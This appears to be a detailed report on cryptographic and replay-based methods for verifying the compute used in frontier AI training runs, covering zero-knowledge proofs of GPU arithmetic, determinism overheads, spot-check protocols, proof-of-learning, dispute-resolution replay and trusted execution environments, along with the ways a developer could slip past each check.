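The IEEE 754 standard defines how computers should round floating-point numbers. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose writing its rules as equations, or constraints, in a finite field. The prover splits each number into its sign, exponent and mantissa, which are all integers. To multiply two numbers, it multiplies the mantissas and adds the exponents. For example, 12 is 1.5 × 2^3 and 0.625 is 1.25 × 2^−1, so their product is 1.875 × 2^2, or 7.5.

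Addition takes more work because the prover has to shift one mantissa so that the exponents match, add the mantissas, and prove that it rounded the sum correctly. The proof of rounding has to show which bits were dropped and that the prover rounded in the correct direction given those bits.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that one multiply-accumulate (a multiplication whose result the chip adds to a running total) takes about 90 constraints. They have not measured this, and put the plausible range at 50 to 150. Non-linear functions of a single 16-bit number are easier to prove, because the prover can use a lookup table of the chip's outputs.

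The main problem is the number of multiply-accumulates, since the proof has to cover each one separately unless it uses a shortcut like Freivalds' check. For a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, a single matrix product in the attention part of one layer takes about 5 × 10^13 constraints. At the assumed rate of a million constraints per second, one GPU would need about 19 months to prove this product, which an H100 at 40% utilisation could compute in about three milliseconds. This is why Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues would check only a random sample of the entries.

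The constraints also have to match the arithmetic the chip performs. *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores* (Khattak and Mikaitis, 2025) reports that the matrix-multiplication units in AI chips don't comply with the IEEE 754 standard and that their results differ between chip generations. A circuit that followed the standard could reject the output of an honest developer's GPU.

Researchers have worked out many of the rules by experiment. To find the order of additions, Badash and colleagues gave some of a chip's inputs huge values that cancelled out, and gave the rest tiny values. If the result was the same as when the huge values were all zero, the chip must have added the huge values separately from the tiny ones. Other tests showed how the chip rounds and how many bits it keeps during the calculation.

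The resulting software, Hawkeye, runs on an ordinary processor and reproduced every bit of the 4,096 × 4,096 matrix products in the tests. It covers three generations of Nvidia chips and three number formats, but the user needs to know which GPU did the original work. Khattak and Mikaitis built similar models for four of Nvidia's data-centre chips, including the H100 and B200.

Circuit designers can copy these models, but each type of chip still needs its own circuit. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues say that generating such circuits automatically is an open problem. Their estimate of 90 constraints assumes standard IEEE rounding, so a real matrix unit could need a different number.

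### Proving that a result is close enough

Bitan, DeStefano and colleagues take another approach in *Sum-check protocol for approximate computations* (2025), which they presented at the EUROCRYPT 2026 cryptography conference. Their version of sumcheck lets the verifier accept values that nearly match, so the proof doesn't depend on how a chip rounds or in what order it adds. The verifier picks its random points from the real or complex numbers, where "nearly equal" has a useful meaning.

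The protocol has two error thresholds. The smaller one, δ, sets how much mismatch the verifier tolerates in its checks. The larger one, Δ, is the size of error that the verifier wants to catch. Informally, Bitan and colleagues prove that:

- an honest prover always passes if its rounding errors are small enough compared with δ
- if the claimed sum is off by more than Δ, the chance that the verifier accepts it is at most about

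vd/|S| + 2^v × ((v + 1) × δ/Δ)^(1/c)

Here the sum has 2^v terms, d is the degree of the polynomial in each variable, and |S| is the number of points that the verifier chooses from. For complex numbers, c is about 2d. The first term is the same as in ordinary sumcheck. The second term comes from tolerating mismatches and is small only if Δ is vastly larger than δ.

The gap has to be so large because, in the approximate version of sumcheck, a cheating prover can make a false claim slightly less wrong in each round, until the remaining error is below the tolerance. In ordinary sumcheck, a false claim stays false unless the prover gets lucky with one of the random points.

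Suppose a prover multiplies two lists of about a billion numbers, entry by entry, and adds up the results. For the verifier to catch a false total even half the time, the smallest error it aims to catch (Δ) must be 2^111 times as large as its tolerance (δ). Catching errors above 0.001 would then require a tolerance of about 4 × 10^−37. Raising the ratio to 2^227 reduces the chance of accepting a false total to below one in a billion.

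The extra 111 bits of precision would fit in two 64-bit words, which a computer can handle. But the FP32 format that AI chips commonly use for running totals has only 24 significant bits, so the prover couldn't use those totals directly and would have to redo the arithmetic at much higher precision.

In November 2026, Das, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic*, extended the idea from one sum to whole circuits of additions and multiplications, using an approximate version of the GKR protocol. If y is the claimed output and C(x) is the exact one, the thresholds Δ₀ and Δ work like this:

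| Error in the claimed output | Result |
|---|---|
| \|y − C(x)\| is at most Δ₀ | An honest prover always passes |
| \|y − C(x)\| is between Δ₀ and Δ | No guarantee |
| \|y − C(x)\| is more than Δ | Every prover fails, except with a small probability chosen in advance |

Like ordinary GKR, the protocol works back from the output to the input. Das and colleagues set the tolerances in the opposite direction, starting from the final check on the input, so that a large error in the output stays detectable at every layer. The precision their proof requires grows roughly in proportion to the number of layers in the circuit.

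These are mathematical results, and a practical prover is still some way off. Bitan and colleagues say that a complete system would need commitments that remain secure when values are approximate, and that someone would have to build it to measure its speed. Das and colleagues have a zero-knowledge version, but its proofs grow nearly in proportion to the size of the secret input, which for a training step would include all the weights. Their circuits also lack functions such as ReLU, so a training proof would have to approximate these or handle them separately.

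A loose tolerance would also let a dishonest developer cheat. In BF16, another 16-bit format, rounding can shift a weight of about 0.01 by up to 0.00003. If the proof tolerated an error of that size at every step, the developer could push the weight to zero in about 330 steps. By nudging every weight in this way, it could steer the declared run towards a model trained elsewhere with far more compute. To prevent this, the tolerance would have to be small enough that the errors added up over the whole run were still negligible.

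### Why exact checks need determinism

A computation is deterministic if it gives bit-for-bit the same result every time. A frontier run produces too many intermediate values to store, so a developer would commit to them during training, delete most of them, and recompute them when it had to prove a step. If a single bit came out differently, the recomputed values wouldn't match the commitment, and even an honest developer would fail the check. Replay, in which an inspector has part of the training repeated, needs determinism for the same reason.

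Rounding alone doesn't make a computation unpredictable. In Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a GPU repeats the same matrix product 1,000 times and gets identical results. Results vary when the order of additions depends on timing. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a Chinese language model, says this often happens because of atomic additions, in which each part of the chip adds its result to a shared total as soon as that result is ready. Fixing the order makes some parts of the chip wait for others.

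Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues measured the slowdown while training a Llama model with seven billion parameters on eight H100s:

| Text length (tokens) | Normal time per step | Deterministic time per step | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 531.8 ms | 540.3 ms | 1.6% |
| 4,096 | 999.1 ms | 1,038.0 ms | 3.9% |
| 8,192 | 1,129.9 ms | 1,222.0 ms | 8.2% |

Most of the slowdown came from the backward pass of attention. Making that pass deterministic increased its running time by 23% to 82%, with larger increases for longer texts. Other matrix products added about 0.8% to the total time, and communication between the chips added almost nothing.

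In the test, each chip processed different examples. Large runs often add tensor parallelism, which splits a matrix product across several chips and then adds up their partial results. Within a server, Nvidia's fast method for this addition isn't deterministic for messages above 128 megabytes. The deterministic settings that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues tested reduced bandwidth by 64% or 89%.

They estimate that the better of these settings could add 6–10% to the time per step, or much less if the chips can communicate while they compute. They haven't tested this on a full training run. As a fix, they suggest a custom program that always adds the eight chips' results in the same order. *Detent* (2026) describes an existing system, TBIK, that keeps the order of addition constant so that the outputs match however many chips share the work.

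*DeepSeek-V4* reports using deterministic software for large-scale training and for inference "with minimal performance overhead". DeepSeek wanted determinism for debugging and for consistent results across the stages of training. Developers may therefore adopt it for reasons unrelated to verification, which would make verification easier to add.

Reinforcement learning also requires the model to generate text deterministically. This is harder because a chip may add numbers in a different order depending on how many requests it processes together. In September 2025, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* reported that deterministic generation caused a slowdown of about 34%, compared with 61.5% for Thinking Machines Lab's first version. By November 2026, *Detent* reported close to normal speed.

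Software that is deterministic on one type of chip can give different results on another. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, trained models at higher precision than they needed and rounded the intermediate results. When a result was close to the boundary between rounding up and rounding down, the trainer recorded which way it went, so that an auditor with a different GPU could round it the same way. This gave identical weights on three types of GPU, but the largest model had only 117 million parameters and the records took up a lot of storage.

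Hardware faults are another obstacle. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite estimates that chips silently corrupt a value about once every 10,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours. A run of ten million GPU-hours would contain 100 to 1,000 such errors. Even an honest developer could not reproduce the affected values, and a dishonest one could blame a deliberate change on a fault.

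## Could spot checks make a frontier-scale run provable?

Spot checks could make it practical to check a run the size of Llama 3.1 405B, but they would give only a statistical guarantee, and nobody has built such a system. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues published the most detailed design in June 2026. The developer commits to its computations during training, and the verifier later picks random pieces for the developer to prove. Enough checks are almost certain to catch widespread cheating, but they would probably miss a single falsified step, which can be enough to defeat a compute limit.

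### Before training

The developer first writes a machine-readable description of one complete training step. It lists the operations in every layer, the matrix sizes, the number formats and rounding rules, and the order in which chips add up their results. It also includes the random seeds that decide which examples go into each batch. The developer then publishes a single hash that combines three others:

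commitment = hash(hash of the description, Merkle root of the dataset, Merkle root of the starting weights)

The description stays private. An outsider could work out the number of layers and the model's rough size from the public record, but little else.

At this point the developer has only declared what it intends to run. To tie the declaration to real computation, the verifier picks random examples from the committed dataset, and the developer trains on them for one step. It then proves that the examples came from the dataset and that the step followed the description. The developer can't prepare this step in advance because it doesn't know which examples the verifier will pick. The resulting weights become the first entry in a public record of the run.

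The proof of the first step doesn't show that the starting weights were random. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues leave that check to a later version, so the starting-weights loophole remains for now.

### During training

At every step, the developer's chips compute Merkle roots for six arrays of numbers in each layer: the layer's input and output, and four arrays from its attention calculation. The developer also commits to the new weights. These commitments go into a hash chain, in which each entry depends on the one before, so changing an old entry would change every later one.

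Even with a chain like this, a developer could publish consistent commitments for a small run while its chips worked on something else. The design therefore adds a network tap, which the developer doesn't control, on the links between servers. The tap hashes the traffic into its own Merkle tree. Because the training is deterministic, repeating a step should produce the same messages, and the verifier can compare them with the tap's record.

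The preferred tap is a device that the verifier owns and installs. A programmable network card with signed firmware could do the same job sooner, but the verifier would have to trust the card's manufacturer.

The developer uses the Poseidon hash function because checking one number against a Merkle root inside a proof then takes only about 1,500 constraints. The tap uses SHA-256, which hardware can compute much faster, but a similar check takes about 150,000 constraints. The proof needs far more checks against the developer's record than against the tap's, so using Poseidon for the developer's record keeps the total number of constraints down.

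### Choosing what to check

The verifier picks a random seed before training and publishes a commitment to it. When training ends, the verifier signs the last entry in the chain, which freezes the record, and only then reveals the seed. A fixed rule turns the seed into a list of steps, layers and individual numbers to check.

The order matters because a developer who knew the list in advance could cheat on everything not on it. The commitment also stops the verifier from changing the seed after seeing the record. If the developer can't produce a number on the list, it fails the audit, and the verifier doesn't pick a replacement.

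The developer therefore has to be able to recover any step of the run. The weights of a 405-billion-parameter model take up 810 gigabytes in a 16-bit format. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues allow 81 terabytes for storing the weights from the latest 100 steps. Storing them for all 100,000 steps of their assumed run would take 81,000 terabytes.

A developer could instead save occasional checkpoints and replay the training from the nearest one. Another option is to audit the run in windows, perhaps 100 steps at a time, and delete the data once each window passes. The paper describes this variant but doesn't extend its main security result to it.

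### Proving one number

To answer a challenge, the developer reloads the weights, repeats the relevant computation on its GPUs, and gives the intermediate values to a zkVM. The zkVM doesn't repeat the training. It runs a public program that treats those values as unverified hints and checks them against the commitments. For one number in the output of a matrix product, the program checks that:

1. The row of inputs matches the Merkle root for the layer's input.
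2. The column of weights matches the Merkle root for the weights at that step.
3. Multiplying and adding them, with the chip's rounding, gives exactly the claimed number.
4. That number matches the Merkle root for the output.
5. If the number crossed the network, it also appears in the right place in the tap's record.

The zkVM would use eight precompiles, which are ready-made circuits for common operations. One handles the multiply-and-adds in matrix products, and others cover hashing, division, square roots and similar functions. Emulating one multiply-and-add with ordinary processor instructions would take about 1,000 cycles, while the precompile would use an estimated 90 constraints.

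Each layer has a separate proof. The root of one layer's output must equal the root of the next layer's input, and the new weights must follow from the old weights and the gradient. Recursion then combines the proofs into a single proof of about 200 kilobytes.

To reduce hashing during training, the developer commits to two of each layer's intermediate arrays only when it repeats the step, after the verifier has revealed the seed. If the seed also decided which numbers to check in those arrays, the developer could make only those numbers correct. The verifier would therefore need to choose the numbers to check with fresh randomness, after the developer has committed to these arrays.

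### Keeping the FLOP total under the limit

The running FLOP total must stay at or below the declared maximum, and verifying it requires a proof of every step. Spot checks leave most steps without proofs, so a sampled step would start from a total that nobody had verified.

The developer could fix this by proving the additions for every step, including steps whose training it doesn't prove. The private description determines how many FLOP each step takes, and one addition and comparison together take fewer than 100 constraints. For 100,000 steps, that is fewer than ten million constraints, which would take one GPU about ten seconds at the speed that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues assume.

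This would prove the size of the declared run. Showing that the developer did only what it declared would depend on the spot checks and the tap. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect these to detect extra compute more easily than other kinds of cheating.

The same method could prove that a run stayed under a limit on training tokens or contained no reinforcement learning. It could also show that the share of the data a public classifier flags as dangerous stayed under a limit, though the proof would estimate that share from a sample.

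### The arithmetic for a 405B model

If a fraction f of the numbers in an array is wrong and the verifier checks k of them at random, the chance of missing every wrong one is

(1 − f)^k

With f = 1% and k = 4,605, this is about 10^−20. Catching rarer errors with the same certainty takes more samples:

| Share of numbers that are wrong | Samples needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 437 |
| 1% | 4,605 |
| 0.1% | 46,052 |

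Spot checks are very likely to miss a single wrong number. A layer's output for 2,048 tokens contains 33.5 million numbers, so a check of 4,605 samples would include the wrong one about once in 7,300 attempts.

Attention gets a weaker check. GPUs compute it without storing the intermediate results, so checking one output number means redoing the calculation across the whole text. To limit this work, the design samples only 500 numbers from each attention output. If 1% of the numbers in an output were wrong, the check would miss them all about 0.7% of the time.

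Proving one number in a typical matrix product requires checking 16,384 multiply-and-add operations at 90 constraints each, or about 1.5 million constraints. Proving 4,605 numbers from each of the main matrix products, plus the attention samples, takes about 2.1 × 10^11 constraints per layer. Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers, so one sampled step takes 2.6 × 10^13 constraints.

If each GPU proves a million constraints per second, 1,024 GPUs would need about seven hours to prove the step, which would cost $14,000. Proving all of the step's matrix products without sampling would take 5.5 × 10^18 constraints, or about 174 years on the same GPUs.

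The verifier can also ask for smaller proofs. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest this mix:

| What the developer proves | Number of proofs | Time for each on 1,024 GPUs | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One operation | 10,000 | 20 seconds | $120,000 |
| One layer, forward or backward | 500 | 1.8 minutes | $30,000 |
| Six consecutive layers, forward or backward | 100 | 11 minutes | $36,000 |
| A whole step | 10 | 7 hours | $140,000 |

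The total is $326,000, or 0.33% of an assumed training budget of $100 million.

These figures may be much too low because they are based on a step that processes only 2,048 tokens. A frontier training step might process 16 million, about 8,000 times as many. Each number in a weight's gradient is a sum over all those tokens. Checking 4,605 such sums in every weight matrix would raise the total to roughly 6 × 10^15 constraints, over 200 times the paper's estimate. The seven hours would become more than two months. The verifier could check a few small groups of tokens instead, but it could then miss errors in the others.

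The budget for Merkle checks also looks too small. It allows six checks per sampled number, but one matrix-product entry depends on 16,384 inputs and 16,384 weights, and the proof has to match all of them to commitments. If the Merkle tree has a separate leaf for each number, hashing one row of 16,384 takes about 1.2 million constraints, nearly as many as the arithmetic takes. Grouping many numbers in each leaf would reduce the number of constraints.

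### Slowing down the training run

Creating the record would also slow down training. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate the total overhead at 2–10%, or $2–10 million for a $100 million run:

| Source of overhead | Share of training cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Determinism | 1.6–8.2% | Measured |
| Hashing | 0.5–1.5% | Estimate for an optimised program |
| Storing recent weights | Under 0.1% | Estimate |

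Only the determinism figure comes from measuring a complete training step, in the seven-billion-parameter test described earlier. A less optimised hashing program would add 1.6–3.3%.

For 2,048 tokens, the chips would have to hash about 35 gigabytes. The paper allows 300 to 450 milliseconds for this, mostly in parallel with training, based on a GPU hashing speed of 80 to 120 gigabytes per second. The paper doesn't specify whether Poseidon can reach that speed. This is a serious question because Poseidon is slow outside a proof, which is why the tap uses SHA-256.

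Evidence from a similar system suggests that 2–10% is optimistic. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* describes a fine-tuning system that commits to intermediate values, then reruns randomly chosen parts in trusted hardware. The system slowed training by 11–36%. For a 14-billion-parameter model, it also had to store 179 to 304 gigabytes of records for every 2,048 training examples.

### What the checks can miss

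Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues prove an upper limit on the chance that a run with false steps passes the audit. It adds up several possible failures:

- The sample contains no bad steps.
- It contains a bad step, but misses the bad layers or numbers within it.
- The developer breaks a commitment or forges a zkVM proof.
- The developer predicts the seed, or the verifier changes it.
- Someone breaks the random sampling rule's cryptography or forges the verifier's signature.

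The first is the largest. If 1% of the steps are bad and the verifier samples 1,000 steps, the chance that it picks none of the bad ones is

0.99^1,000 ≈ 4.3 × 10^−5

or about one in 23,000. But proving 1,000 whole steps would cost around $14 million, or 14% of the training budget. The suggested $326,000 pays for only ten whole-step proofs, which would miss all the bad steps about 90% of the time.

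The 10,000 single-operation proofs help a lot if the bad steps are wrong throughout, because about 100 of the proofs would check an operation in a bad step. They help much less if the developer falsified only one large matrix product in each bad step. A step contains about 2,600 of these products, counting the backward pass, so 10,000 random checks would have about a 4% chance of finding a false one.

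A single bad step is harder still to catch. With 1,000 samples from a run of T steps, the chance of catching it is about 1,000/T, or 1% for a run of 100,000 steps. Training on 15.6 trillion tokens at 16 million per step takes nearly a million steps, so the chance is about 0.1%.

A developer could hide almost any amount of compute behind a single step. Suppose it declares a modest run and secretly trains a model with the same architecture for much longer. Partway through the declared run, it replaces the weights with those of the secret model and records the change as an ordinary update. All the other steps are genuine, and the FLOP total includes only the declared steps. If the verifier doesn't sample the step with the swap, the certificate will look valid.

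*There is no need for mutually trusted chips* says verification should ensure that any evasion is either very likely to be caught or too small to matter. A weight swap would be neither. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee is "detection-grade". They mention a possible future version that would prove every step recursively, but it isn't ready to deploy.

A remedy that needs less computation might be to check a few weight updates at every step. The AdamW update rule limits how far a weight can move in one step, so no gradient, even a false one, could produce a sudden switch to a very different model. Based on the paper's figures, checking 100 random weights would take roughly a million constraints per step, and the proofs for 100,000 steps would take about two minutes on 1,024 GPUs. The developer would have to keep or recreate the weights and the optimizer's running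 averages for every step, so this check would probably have to happen in windows while training continued. A developer could still spread the change over many false updates, but the ordinary spot checks would then have more bad steps to find.

### Unsolved parts

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list 13 open problems. The riskiest is proving the backward pass. When the paper appeared, nobody had proved backpropagation for a language model in the floating-point arithmetic that GPUs use, even for one with a million parameters. The paper sets that as the first target. If it hit a fundamental obstacle, the whole protocol would need a redesign.

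Spot checks would also need a faster deterministic backward pass for attention and a way to work out which bytes on the network correspond to which numbers in the model. The matching is difficult because Nvidia's communication library arranges data differently depending on its settings, and chips often send partial sums instead of finished results. Possible solutions include a modified version of the library, a separate program that translates the traffic into a standard format, or an official mode from Nvidia.

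The tap would also have to hash at least 400 gigabits per second, and no open, formally verified device does this. Nvidia's BlueField-3 network card reaches about 80. Neither type of tap would capture traffic between GPUs inside the same server, where much of the communication happens when several chips share a matrix product. The security analysis assumes that the developer hasn't compromised the tap.

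The zkVM is another weak point. *SoK* (2026), a review of security tools for zero-knowledge proofs, found that no zkVM had been formally verified from end to end and that most precompiles remained unverified. Existing verification covers a few individual circuits, mainly for hashing. The training protocol would also need new, verified precompiles for floating-point arithmetic. *SoK* also notes that AI is making it easier to keep formal verification up to date as the software changes.

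### The parts of frontier training it leaves out

The protocol covers only the initial training of dense models in a single data centre. Frontier developers now also use mixture-of-experts models, reinforcement learning and training across several data centres. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues say that covering these would require additions to the protocol but not a redesign.

For a mixture-of-experts model, the record would also have to show which sub-networks processed each token, and the proof would check that choice, including how the model breaks ties. Data would move between chips in a pattern that depends on the text, so matching network traffic to the model's numbers would be harder.

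For reinforcement learning, a proof must include evidence that the model generated its own training examples as declared. The developer would commit to the random seeds for generating text and to the method of scoring it. If another model scores the text, the proof may also have to cover that model's training. The paper recommends starting with maths and coding problems that an ordinary program can grade.

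Generating text can take more FLOP than training on it, so a certificate that covers only the initial training could place a model below a threshold that its total compute exceeds.

If a run were spread across several data centres, the verifier would need taps at every site and a way to combine their records, even if other companies owned some of the links between sites.

The 36-month estimate is for a deployable proof of concept of the basic protocol and assumes coordinated progress on the open problems. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues compare it with six to ten years for designing, manufacturing and installing special verification chips. A demonstration on a dense model by mid-2029 seems possible, but certifying a typical frontier run by then seems much less likely because the extensions are still research problems.

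### Progress since June 2026

Nobody appears to have published a working prototype or a proof of the missing backward pass. In October, Liang and colleagues justified testing only the finished model by calling proofs of the training process "prohibitively slow". Their objection applies to proving every step, which spot checks avoid.

The November survey *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* lists the protocol, "commit first, prove later", as an open research problem. The unresolved questions are how much overhead the constant commitments would add and how sampling rates translate into detection guarantees. The survey cites the paper under a more cautious title, *Proposals and challenges for zero-knowledge verification of frontier AI training*.

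Other work also supports sampling from a committed record. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes a system that relies on network taps and random checks but keeps zero-knowledge proofs as a fallback.

Wang, one of the paper's three authors, has since obtained a grant to develop affordable protocols, starting with FLOP limits for initial training. In the application, Manifund's *Postdoc work on building affordable zero-knowledge protocols* (2026), Wang requests about $8,000 a month for four to twelve months. Wang plans to formalise the protocols in proof assistants such as Lean and look for attacks on them, while a separate team builds prototypes. According to the application, the project would most likely fail because no protocol turns out to be both secure and affordable.

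## Do cheaper checks give enough certainty?

Checks that need less compute than a complete zero-knowledge proof can give good evidence that a declared run happened as described, but each one replaces some of the cryptography with trust in a person, a company or a secret program. Most also require someone outside the company to see the model's weights. Published figures for these checks range from about 1% to more than 100% of the training run's compute, compared with roughly 1,000 times the run's compute for a complete proof. Nobody has tested any of them on a frontier run.

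### Replaying parts of a run

The simplest way to check a computation is to repeat it. In *Proof-of-Learning*, Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) proposed repeating only parts of a training run. The developer saves the weights at regular checkpoints and records which examples it used at each step. The verifier then trains from one checkpoint on the recorded examples and compares the result with the next checkpoint, allowing for small differences because chips round differently. It concentrates on the intervals in which the weights changed most.

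Saving checkpoints less often takes less storage but makes each replay longer. For a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, saving a checkpoint every 1,000 steps of a million-step run would take 810 terabytes, and replaying ten intervals would take 1% of the original compute. The verifier would see the weights, the training settings and the data for those intervals.

Jia and colleagues designed proof-of-learning to settle disputes over who owned a model and to check the work of hired machines. It guards against people who did less training than they claim, such as a thief with a copied model, so a valid proof is evidence of a minimum amount of work, not a maximum. Under a compute threshold, however, a developer gains by declaring less training than it did. Srivastava and colleagues note that early versions could also be forged.

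If a run starts from an existing model, the scheme requires a separate proof-of-learning for that model, and so on back to random weights. This rule would still be useful for compute limits because it would make the starting-weights loophole harder to exploit.

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud set a harder goal in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023), which they call proof-of-training-data. It is meant to catch a developer that has plenty of compute and lies about what it trained on. (Shavit separately proposed that chips save snapshots of the weights for inspectors.) To check by replaying all training, a government would have to use as much compute on audits as every AI developer combined.

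Choi and colleagues instead fix the starting weights and the order of the data with a seed derived from a hash of the whole dataset. Changing a single bit of the data would give completely different starting weights and data order, so it is hard to find a false dataset that fits the finished model.

They also make use of a quirk of training, which is that a model briefly fits the examples it has just seen better than it fits other text. For any example, the verifier can calculate

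memorisation = average loss on unseen text − loss on the example

If the developer really trained on a set of examples just before saving a checkpoint, the model's average memorisation of them should peak at that checkpoint. Testing 1% of the examples is enough, so the new tests use 1.3% of the training compute. Replaying any suspicious intervals takes additional compute.

For a compute threshold, the main worry is undeclared data, because training on it takes undeclared compute. The memorisation test can't find such data, since the verifier doesn't know which examples to test. In an experiment with GPT-2, Choi and colleagues added 50% more data to one of the run's 18 intervals, which increased the total compute by about 3%. The weights moved suspiciously far in that interval, and replaying it exposed the mismatch. But Choi and colleagues concede that a modest amount of extra data in a few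 intervals would go unnoticed.

The method doesn't work for reinforcement learning, because the model generates its own examples during training and nobody can fix their order in advance. It also requires the verifier to see the data, weights and code. Choi and colleagues suggest running the checks on computers that both sides trust and that have no network connection.

### Settling disputes by replay

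Srivastava and colleagues' system leaves most runs unchecked. The developer keeps a Merkle tree of its checkpoints. If a client suspects cheating, an auditor retrains the model with the same data, settings and random seeds, and builds its own tree. The developer passes if the two Merkle roots match. Otherwise, the two sides use binary search to find where their runs diverged, so a judge doesn't have to repeat the whole run.

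Suppose the run has 1,000,000 steps and the developer's weights first differ from the auditor's after step 700,000. The two sides begin by comparing fingerprints of the weights at the halfway point:

| Round | Step compared | Fingerprints | The divergence lies between steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500,000 | Match | 500,000 and 1,000,000 |
| 2 | 750,000 | Differ | 500,000 and 750,000 |
| 3 | 625,000 | Match | 625,000 and 750,000 |
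| 4 | 687,500 | Match | 687,500 and 750,000 |
| 5 | 718,750 | Differ | 687,500 and 718,750 |

Each round halves the interval. About 20 rounds are enough, because 2^20 is slightly more than a million. The two sides then agree on the weights after step 699,999 and disagree on the weights after step 700,000, so the judge only has to repeat one step. In a run of 10^25 FLOP, that step takes 10^19 FLOP, or seven hours on one H100 (ignoring that a frontier model wouldn't fit in its memory). A developer that refuses to reveal a fingerprint fails the audit.

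This works only if honest runs match bit for bit, which is why the developer must keep the rounding records described earlier. In tests, training took the developer 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual and the auditor 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. The compressed records for a single GPT-2 step of 512 tokens took about 20 megabytes. At the same rate per token, training Llama 3.1 405B would need about 600,000 terabytes, and a model that large would produce more records per token. The auditor used only about 20 of the recorded decisions per step, so the records could be much smaller if someone found a way to predict which ones the auditor will need.

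*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) has two or more companies do the same training job and lets a referee settle any disagreement. The client gets the correct result if at least one company is honest, but the referee will accept a false result if all of them cheat.

Verde needs fewer rounds than binary search because each company sends up to about 100 fingerprints at a time. For a million steps, the fingerprints could be 10,000 steps apart in round one, 100 apart in round two and one apart in round three. Between rounds, the companies retrain the disputed interval to produce the next set of fingerprints, which adds about 1% to the run's compute.

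The referee then narrows the dispute to one operation within the step, such as a matrix product. The referee can often tell from the commitments who is lying, and has to compute something only if the companies agree on the operation's inputs but disagree on its output. This computation takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model, so a small organisation could do it.

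Verde makes every GPU add numbers in the same order, instead of keeping rounding records. This made training a one-billion-parameter Llama model 67% slower on an A100 and 374% slower on a T4, an older and smaller chip. The software supports only 32-bit numbers and one GPU at a time, while frontier training uses smaller number formats and thousands of GPUs.

Both systems could put an upper bound on the compute in a declared run, because everyone agrees on the training procedure beforehand and can count its operations. The starting weights and data would still need separate evidence, as they do with a zero-knowledge proof. The bigger obstacle is that someone has to repeat the whole run. At frontier scale, few organisations other than the developer's rivals have enough hardware for that, and a rival repeating the run would see the developer's weights and data.

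### Training Witnesses

*Training Witnesses* (September 2026) describes a system that records every step of a training run and replays about 1% of them, instead of repeating the whole run. Its designers want to make machine learning research easier to trust, and they run a public leaderboard of certified training runs.

Recording all the weights at every step would be too slow, so the system records a sketch. It multiplies the weights in each row of a matrix by fixed random numbers and adds up the results. It does this several times with different random numbers, then hashes the totals. With one total per row, a developer who changed one weight would have to change at least one more to keep the total the same. With 20 totals per row, the developer would have to change at least 21 weights in that row to keep them all the same.

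The records form a hash chain, and the system signs each one with a single-use key, so the developer can't rewrite a step later. A pseudorandom rule decides whether to replay a step only after the developer has committed to the weights before and after it. A replay checks the sketch, the optimizer's running averages and one randomly chosen weight.

The designers tested the system on models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. At the largest size, on two GPUs, training took at most 19% longer than usual and used at most 11% more memory.

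The paper's soundness theorem limits the chance that a false record passes. If a single invalid step escapes detection with probability at most ε, a run with k invalid steps passes with probability at most ε^k. With a 1% replay rate, ε is at least 0.99, so the best that the theorem can promise is:

| Invalid steps | Limit on the chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 500 | 0.7% |

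The system is therefore good at catching widespread cheating but, like other spot checks, would probably miss a weight swap in a single step.

The guarantee is much weaker for tiny changes. Suppose an invalid step altered only 21 weights, in a way that left the sketch unchanged. To catch it, the system would have to replay that step and happen to check one of those weights. In a model with two billion parameters, the chance is about one in ten billion. Because the theorem has to cover this worst case, its theoretical guarantee for a model of that size is very weak.

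The experiments are more encouraging. The system almost always caught undeclared training data in amounts that could seriously corrupt a model. The designers also tried adjusting a model's weights to evade the sketch, but could not change the model's behaviour much without being detected. However, they spread the undeclared data evenly over the run, which makes it easiest to find by random replay.

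All of this depends on the attestor, the program that signs the records and controls the replays, which runs on the developer's own machine. The security proof assumes that a zkVM or something equally secure guarantees the attestor's behaviour. To save time, the working system instead uses an obfuscated program, whose code and keys are scrambled so they are hard to read or change. The designers assume that the developer can't forge the program's output, copy its code or modify it. That may be good enough for a research leaderboard, but a company trying to evade a law would have more reason to reverse-engineer the program and more experts to do it.

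The record also doesn't include a FLOP total, and a verifier could work one out only if the developer revealed its training program. To support fine-tuning, the system accepts any starting weights, so earlier training could go uncounted. The verifier needs access to both the starting and final weights.

### Trusted execution environments

A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a chip that even the machine's owner can't inspect or alter. The chip encrypts the data and issues a signed report of the software it loaded at launch (Asad and Grunseid, 2026, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*). Anyone checking the report relies on keys that trace back to the chip's manufacturer.

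Chips that can report which program they are running could provide a compute total without exposing the weights. The developer would load a training program that counts its own operations and signs the total at the end. The verifier could use the chip's report to confirm that this was the approved program and not an altered copy. The total would not include compute used on other machines.

Training this way used to be slow. *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that it took 8.7 times as long on average with four GPUs, and 41.6 times as long for GPT-2-XL. The GPUs exchange gradients at every step, and the sender has to encrypt each message and the receiver has to decrypt it. Sending fewer, larger messages reduced the slowdown for GPT-2-XL to about three times.

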